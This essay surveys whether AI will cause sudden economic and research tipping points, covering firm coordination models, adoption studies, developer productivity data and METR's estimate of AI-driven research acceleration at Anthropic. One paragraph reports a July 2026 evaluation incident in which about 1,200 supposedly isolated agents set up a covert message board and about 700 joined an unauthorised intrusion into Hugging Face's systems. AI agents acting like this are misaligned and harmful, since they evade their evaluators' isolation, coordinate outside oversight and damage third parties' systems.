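An AI that outperforms each employee at a firm may still be unable to replace them as a group, because a firm also depends on how its employees work together. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and the AI researcher Shane Legg, all at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence, or skill at individual tasks, from coordination, or how well workers build on each other's work as their number grows. Their model lets people and copies of an AI work in the same firm or in competing ones.

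In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. The product needs both skills, so a low score in either lowers overall competence. A coder alone has an overall competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and 5 overall. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than any individual coder or writer but less competent than the team. Tests that compare a model with one person at a time can therefore set the competence threshold too low.

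Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In the example, the size with the highest output per worker is

1.75 / (1 − k) − 1,

where k is the workers' average coordination. At k = 0.75, the best size is 6. It rises to 16.5 at 0.90 and to 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra worker adds more to the others' output than the strain of coordinating takes away. In a large enough market, a single giant AI firm would then supply almost everything. Competence does not appear in the formula, so a more skilled AI produces more without making the best firm any larger.

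Progress in AI's task skills and progress in its coordination can displace people differently. With coordination fixed at 0.96, Imas and colleagues raise AI's task skills from 3 to 3.4, and a mixed firm gradually replaces its specialists until none remain at about 3.3. In another run, they fix task skills at 4 and raise coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made up only of AI can undercut firms made up only of people, and the number of specialists with jobs drops from twelve to zero at once. This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so sudden job losses can come before giant firms emerge.

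This model also has a feedback loop. Larger firms gain more from good coordination. If AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm shifts towards AI, which improves its average coordination and lets it grow further. If people coordinate better, a growing firm shifts towards hiring people instead. The loop is limited because the best firm size remains finite as long as average coordination is below 1.

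Current AI seems to be well short of that level. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents increases output by only about 40% to 60%. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason for using many agents. The paper also cites failure rates of 41% to 87% for teams of AI agents, but these come from 2025 research on older models.

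Imas and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026 that is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity evaluations, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the evaluators would score them. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The paper presents this as a failure of coordination. The agents certainly failed to coordinate on the assigned work, but the incident also suggests that large numbers of agents can already act together without being asked.

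The evidence on competence is also mixed. The company Mercor tested models on work in banking, consulting, law and medicine. The models succeeded on 67% of self-contained tasks but only 24% of multi-step workflows. Linking three or four tasks, each with a 67% success rate, would produce a similar drop, although the two sets of tests differ in other ways.

Imas and colleagues conclude that an economy near its tipping point could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small for any benchmark to detect, while one far from it might barely reorganise even after dramatic gains in AI ability. They present these as results of a theoretical model, not forecasts, and expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent anything as extreme as a single giant firm.

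### Three inflection points in a year

People who work with AI every day sometimes notice a threshold when they cross it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes three since November 2025. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents.)

The first came with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but Willison had to correct its work so often that it didn't clearly save him time. The new models usually got the work right the first time. He and many others experimented with the agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January.

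Willison dates the second to June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Given a goal and the right tools, models of this class could keep trying until they solved the problem. He later gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and Fable located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

The third inflection point, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and game development. In a September talk, Willison reassured his audience that people still had a role in making games fun. Weeks later he told Opus 5.5 that his strategy game wasn't fun enough. The model spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and he then found the game deeply entertaining. He has not decided whether Fable 5.2, released in November, marks a fourth inflection point or another incremental improvement.

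Willison's account of the first one closely matches the delegation condition. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), he explains that the models released in November 2025 were incremental improvements, but that they took coding agents across an "invisible line" from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. *November Inflection* (2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, describes another programmer, with almost four decades of experience, who also switched to having AI write the code in late 2025 and has not written a line by hand since.

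Both accounts are enthusiasts' recollections, and the second quotes Willison, so they are not fully independent. They are good evidence that some skilled people now delegate most of their programming. They can't show how common this is or whether people who delegate get more done. Those questions require measurements of uptake and output.

Benchmarks might not have revealed the switch in advance. In 2024, Mollick found that Claude 3.5 scored about the same as GPT-4o on many benchmarks but seemed to understand complex language better. He gave three leading models a passage from *Hamlet* that mentions a ruder name for a flower without stating it, and asked for the flower's other name. Only Claude 3.5 understood what he was asking.

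### Whether the thresholds add up

Willison's list also raises a problem for the tipping point hypothesis, because three inflection points in one year, each for a different kind of work, look more like a series of thresholds than a single one. Other people would draw up different lists. A programmer with good automated tests can check AI's work in minutes, while a colleague without them may need hours, so a model that is worth using for the first may not be worth using for the second.

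Even the strongest models remain uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It falls short because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that most jobs also involve other people and the physical world, where his test doesn't apply.

Many abrupt switches can add up to a smooth change. Suppose 1,000 firms each reorganise when AI quality reaches a certain level, and those levels are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. Each gain of 0.01 then leads 25 firms to switch, so the economy changes gradually even though each firm changes abruptly. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues show mathematically that when firms differ in how well they can use the same AI, their switches can combine into a smooth relationship between labour, capital and output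 for the whole economy.

The thresholds could also be bunched together. If all 1,000 firms had thresholds between 0.76 and 0.78, one good model release could exceed them all. Some bunching is likely with AI, because a handful of companies supply the best models to everyone and a new release can improve many kinds of work on the same day. But a firm still has to notice the change and reorganise around it. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that properly guided models can already do weeks of human work reliably, and that human systems are slow to keep up. Because firms respond at different speeds, they would switch at different times even if their technical thresholds were close together.

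Bunching alone would produce a rapid change, but not a self-sustaining one. In Granovetter's crowd, each person's decision depends on how many others have already joined. If firms delegate only because AI has become good enough, one firm's decision doesn't make the next firm more likely to follow, so there is no cascade. Competition could make one firm's switch encourage others. In the model by Imas and colleagues, AI firms drive firms of people out of business by producing more cheaply, even though those people are as skilled as before.

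## How quickly people and organisations take AI up

Competition is one of several ways a firm's switch to AI can lead others to follow. Uptake tips only if these influences together are strong enough that each switch causes, on average, at least one more.

### From invention to reorganised work

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different things. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four steps. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each step with its own kind of measurement.

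| Step | What happens | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that make AI more capable | Benchmarks |
| Product | Companies turn those methods into something people can use | Studies of how much it helps users |
| First use | People and firms decide to use the product | Surveys |
| Reorganisation | Firms and institutions change their procedures, structures and rules around it | Economic indicators |

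Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" only for the last step, though most writers use it for the whole spread of a technology. Their standard example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged the factory floor around electricity.

A very large number of people have now used AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year to pass 1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Many people use both, so the totals overlap.

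Many people can use AI without using it much. The World Bank slides cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Most US doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

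These figures are old and predate reliable coding agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the choice of measure. The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. That comparison also has a weakness, because households had to buy a computer but could try a chatbot for free.

### Feedbacks that could make uptake tip

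*Imitation* is the most familiar feedback. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the technology-studies newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes early adopters showing others what is possible. The others try the tool and keep it if it works for them. A cascade of imitation therefore tends to stop wherever the tool disappoints. In Granovetter's crowd, by contrast, people join because enough others have joined, whether or not they benefit from rioting. According to the newsletter, uptake of generative AI so far has been normal, even boring.

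*Falling cost* speeds adoption because AI companies spend revenue from customers on better and cheaper models, which attract more customers and bring in more revenue. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that, according to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to start slowing during 2026.

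*Compatible software* could matter more in the long run. An agent is more useful to a firm if it can also operate the systems of the firm's bank, suppliers and customers. As more firms use agents, software makers have more reason to support them, which makes agents more useful to firms that haven't adopted them yet. A similar loop helped electricity spread once there were common standards, grids and appliances.

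*Pressure from rivals* can spread AI even where it adds little, so uptake could reach a tipping point while society gains almost nothing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and scientific research, where competition is intense, AI tends to escalate an arms race. If one side in a lawsuit produces twice as many documents, the other side may need AI just to answer them.

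### Brakes on uptake

Of the things that slow adoption, programmers notice checking first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people about AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Since such requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen a rise in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the rise moderate or significant. The condition for worthwhile delegation assumed that the person who benefits also does the checking. In shared projects, someone can save an hour by submitting AI's work but add two hours to a reviewer's work.

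*Liability and regulation* slow uptake where mistakes are serious. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to prevent most reckless use of AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists court cases, old computer systems and political opposition, and criticises people for dismissing these obstacles with vague remarks about competitive pressure. Pressure to modernise can fail, as in US air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

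Narayanan argues in his slides that AI can gain little more from the internet and now has to learn by doing, including the *tacit knowledge* that experienced workers have but have never written down. If so, improving AI depends on people using it in real work, which takes time, as it did for self-driving cars. This is also a feedback loop, but slow uptake delays the improvements that would make uptake faster.

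*Tasks that people still do* limit the gain from automating the rest. Amodei has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. A worker's output could then rise at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at the 90%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans notes that people may also do the remaining work better. For example, a lawyer who no longer has to review documents can give more attention to strategy.

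### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on these sources of delay to argue that AI is a "normal" technology. They mean that it will affect society through the same long chain of steps as earlier powerful technologies, with transformative effects taking decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

Their argument is compatible with continued progress in AI. Benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, and each step towards widespread use has its own speed limit. Many of those limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. For example, a model that drafts a legal argument in a second does not shorten the court's waiting list. AI also tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, rather than the part that holds the job up. A breakthrough or a disappointing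 new model should therefore have little effect on the strength of the argument.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) concludes that the framework is correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. He argues that people should take self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also concludes that jobs will still become radically different, and that people should build skills that complement AI, including judgment and taste.

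Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the tipping point hypothesis. They agree that capability can keep rising, that delegating to AI can be worthwhile, and that the nature of work can change, but they reject a sudden, self-sustaining shift. They have also become more explicit about where they could be wrong. In their 2025 guide, they presented their framework as holding even if AI improved itself, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be mistaken in that case. In the keynote, they include this exception in their first conclusion. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their opponents also single out this case, expecting rapid acceleration at around the time AI automates AI research.

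The best reply is that AI can itself ease the limits on how quickly it is adopted. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can do some of the work of reorganising a firm, such as connecting old software, drafting compliance documents and training staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point when he dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope", an excuse for what models can't yet do. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is much more trouble than setting up an AI, so they should take on AI at least as quickly if it could do a new employee's job.

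On this view, slow uptake so far mostly reflects missing abilities and is weak evidence of what firms would do once AI had them. Amodei gave Patel a more moderate answer, saying that AI companies still have to do a lot of selling and that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. More than 200 economists and AI researchers also think history may be a poor guide to the pace. In a July 2026 statement, as summarised in CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), they warn of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) counts 16 Nobel laureates among the signatories.

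The reply is strong for limits that consist of office work, but weaker for those that come from courts, licences and customers' trust. It also depends on agents that can work without much supervision. Researchers can best test whether firms are getting such agents in programming.

### A company that ordered double the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the company's code per engineer each month. The company set no spending limit on AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable to adoption. He et al. obtained records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

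The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, then subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

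The extra output does not appear to come from people gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. Working longer accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more. Output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Tacit knowledge could explain part of that difference, although the newer projects also use more modern technology.

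Developers who had used AI more also gained more from it, which formed a kind of feedback loop, though a weak one. In the main estimate, ten times as much accumulated AI-written code is associated with only about 6% more pull requests. Meanwhile, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The company's code review changed most. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss flaws nobody has noticed yet.

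This result is the closest in the study to a tipping point. When AI-written code overloaded the human reviewers, the company moved much of the reviewing to AI, so reviewing became less of a limit on AI-written code. Over ten months, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%. That is slower than a sudden break, but much faster than the decades factories took to reorganise around electricity.

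### From code to finished software

More code does not necessarily mean more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

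They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level with all three tools (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose a stage depends equally on code and human review, with that elasticity. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by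 only 26%.

Some of the difference may arise simply because developers can put more improvements into each release without releasing more often, so the number of releases probably understates the gain. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in all four since mid-2025, though at very different rates, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people have trouble finding them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

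Both developer studies predate the models of summer and autumn 2026, which Willison found could work towards a goal for hours. Such models might ease the bottlenecks by testing and finishing software themselves, though someone would still have to decide what is worth making.

### How many agents one person can direct

The economist Alex Farach, at Microsoft, has modelled that remaining work. In Farach (2026), *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, each worker takes up a share c of a manager's time:

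c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI that helps with coordination, and γ is how effective that AI is. The *floor*, f, is the part that AI cannot remove. A manager can direct at most 1/c workers. With Farach's illustrative values of c₀ = 0.3 and γ = 1, a floor of 6% makes a large difference.

| Amount of AI (K) | Workers per manager, 6% floor | Workers per manager, no floor |
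|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 37 |
| 100 | 16 | 337 |
| Unlimited | 16.7 | No limit |

Each worker initially takes up 12 hours of a manager's 40-hour week, and AI can reduce that to no less than 2.4 hours. However much AI it bought, a firm with 1,000 workers would therefore still need about 64 managers, counting managers of managers. Without the 2.4-hour minimum, that number would keep falling towards zero. Only management time that grows with the number of workers creates this limit, so a fixed duty for each project, such as a weekly meeting, would not.

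The floor consists of consequential decisions where nobody can easily test the options first, such as an editor's decision whether to publish a contested story. If a firm can have agents try several options and keep the best, the decision becomes a matter of computing and is no longer part of the floor.

Farach assumes the floors rather than measuring them, and applies the model to AI agents only by analogy. He cites a benchmark in which models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it would emerge after much further work. But training improved the models' choices, so the floor may not be permanent.

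Even a zero floor would not produce a tipping point by itself. In the model, the number of workers per manager would then grow linearly with the amount of AI, so it would rise only as long as the firm kept adding AI. Uptake would sustain itself only if the extra output paid for more AI. A positive floor is not an absolute barrier, because a firm can hire more managers.

The floor also falls if people stop making the decisions, which is less welcome. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether those approvals were well judged or barely considered.

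### Tipping, ordinary diffusion or shallow use

Employment figures show no broad break in trend so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 170 million. Goldman believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

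The layoff count is a rough guide. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, and one that quietly stops hiring isn't counted. Employment also depends on demand. If AI lets each worker produce ten times as much, employment stays the same if customers also buy ten times as much, but falls by 70% if they buy only three times as much. Gans adds that the work itself can change substantially while pay and hours barely move.

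The growth in users looks like fast but ordinary diffusion. ChatGPT's weekly users grew roughly eightfold between 2023 and October 2025, but OpenAI's figure a year later was only about 1.5 times as high. Gemini's users also grew about 1.5-fold in the most recent year. The number of new users each year is still huge, but percentage growth is slowing, as it does for any product that has already reached much of its market. A cascade also slows once few people remain to join, so the curve alone can't show what drove the growth.

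Outside software, the evidence best fits wide use of AI with fairly shallow change, though much of that evidence is two years old. Programming has gone further, and at the company He and colleagues studied, the change was both fast and deep. Their method cannot show whether developers there influenced one another, because it removes the effect of anything that touched everyone in the same month. Imitation, shared tools and pressure from managers could all contribute to the gap between the 2.09-fold rise in output and the 1.46-fold rise that the main estimate links to each developer's own AI use. Adoption could therefore sustain itself inside some firms, but nobody has yet shown that one firm's switch leads, on average, to at least one other firm switching.

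## AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback in the third claim could also come from AI research, without passing from firm to firm. An *intelligence explosion* is ever faster AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI systems.

### Good, Vinge and Walsh

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a short passage that Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes. It has four steps:

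1. People build an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.

Good assumes the first step, and the second is hard to deny. The third is plausible, since people designed the original machine and it would be a better designer than they are. The fourth follows only if the improvements do not shrink too fast, a premise Good did not state. Walsh gives an example in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the first improvement was 50%, no generation would be more than twice as intelligent as the original machine.

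In 1993, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. By 2023, no one had built a machine of the kind Good described. This counts against Vinge's timing but not the argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

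Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects machines to surpass people but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth in their intelligence. One of his objections is that nothing marks human-level intelligence as a tipping point. Intelligence ranges widely, from cockroaches through mice to people. People differ too, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Some defenders of the tipping point reply that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes the conclusion, since nobody knows whether people are clever enough to build a machine that could start the runaway growth.

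The objection is sound, but as Walsh accepts, some other level of intelligence could still be a tipping point. For AI research, that would be the level at which AI contributes enough to keep the loop going. AI could reach that level while still being worse than people at many other things, or it could pass human level without reaching it.

Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. He pointed out that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. People had worked out every improvement to the algorithms. This objection has weakened because AI now does some of that work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes much of the company's code while engineers direct and review it. Walsh's point about diminishing returns still stands and can be made precise.

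### When each doubling comes sooner

Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling in quality means the same computers can do twice as much useful work. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research effort lets them do about 2.8 times as much.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of software requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, because the easier ideas go first. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did before the last doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

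2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.5, for instance, the next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much effort, which AI supplies at twice the speed, so it takes about 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 26 months |
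| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | Almost 27 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would take only about 29 months. Taken literally, this means that the software would be infinitely good by the end of that period. In Walsh's terms this is hyperbolic growth, like 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1, whereas exponential growth, like 2^t, is finite at every date. Real software would run into limits first, and r would fall as the software approached the best that the hardware could support.

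The threshold is r = 1, where the first and last rows of the table diverge. It corresponds to a gain of 1 in any other feedback loop, except that when r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't level off. AI could therefore keep improving itself for decades without an explosion.

The model assumes full automation from the start, but people still do much of the research. It also holds r constant and leaves out the months that companies need to train each new AI system. Most importantly, it counts labour as the only input to research, although researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

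Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, and the supply of computing power is fixed. Doubling the AI's labour then raises effort only about 1.4-fold. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. At r = 1.5, the doublings that took 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months now take 6, 6.7 and 7.6 months.

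### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that such a loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

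Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

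The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

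*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the making of better AI. It is smaller than Anthropic's overall speedup if AI accounts for only 80% of the increase in pace. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so the research acceleration is about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). With the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, the research acceleration is about 1.3.

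So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and where its conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

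Readers can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 in some detail but have to take the 80% largely on trust. The 80% matters more to the feedback loop, because a company can double its pace without any loop by hiring better people or finding a better training method. The hidden evidence may not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

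METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

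These are reasons for caution, but Anthropic does not seem to have tried to make the speed-up look large. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

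### Explanations that need no loop

After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) proposed a different cause in a running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

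This fits the public scores well, since each company sped up once, roughly twofold, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's attribution for October 2026, but the evidence for that attribution is mostly redacted, so it is not possible to tell from the public data which is right.

The acceleration could also include a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit a substantial jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The unreleased models count against a single jump with no acceleration, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a single jump alone would be a reasonable reading if only public models were included.

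### Eight times the code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code output might raise research output (Kwa, 2026). He stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. In his simplest model, coding and all other work each take half of a researcher's time and matter equally. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else improves, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

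The overall gain stays near 2.8 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, researchers spend almost all their time coding, so the speed-up per hour is only about fourfold.

Research also needs computing power, which coding agents do not supply. If labour has a weight of 55% and computing power 45%, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate falls further if some of the new code is worth less than the old.

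| Quality of the new code | Equivalent gain in old-style code | Gain in researchers' output | Gain in pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Takes 1.5 times as many lines for the same function | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Same, and half of it has almost no value | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Both discounts are realistic. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the models were much older. People also use AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a convenient internal tool. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

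### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A 12-fold speedup looks hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures roughly agree. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She notes that better models come from both better software and more computing power for training, and that only software has sped up. If software used to provide half of all progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds. She uses a range of two to three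 to allow for uncertainty about the cause.

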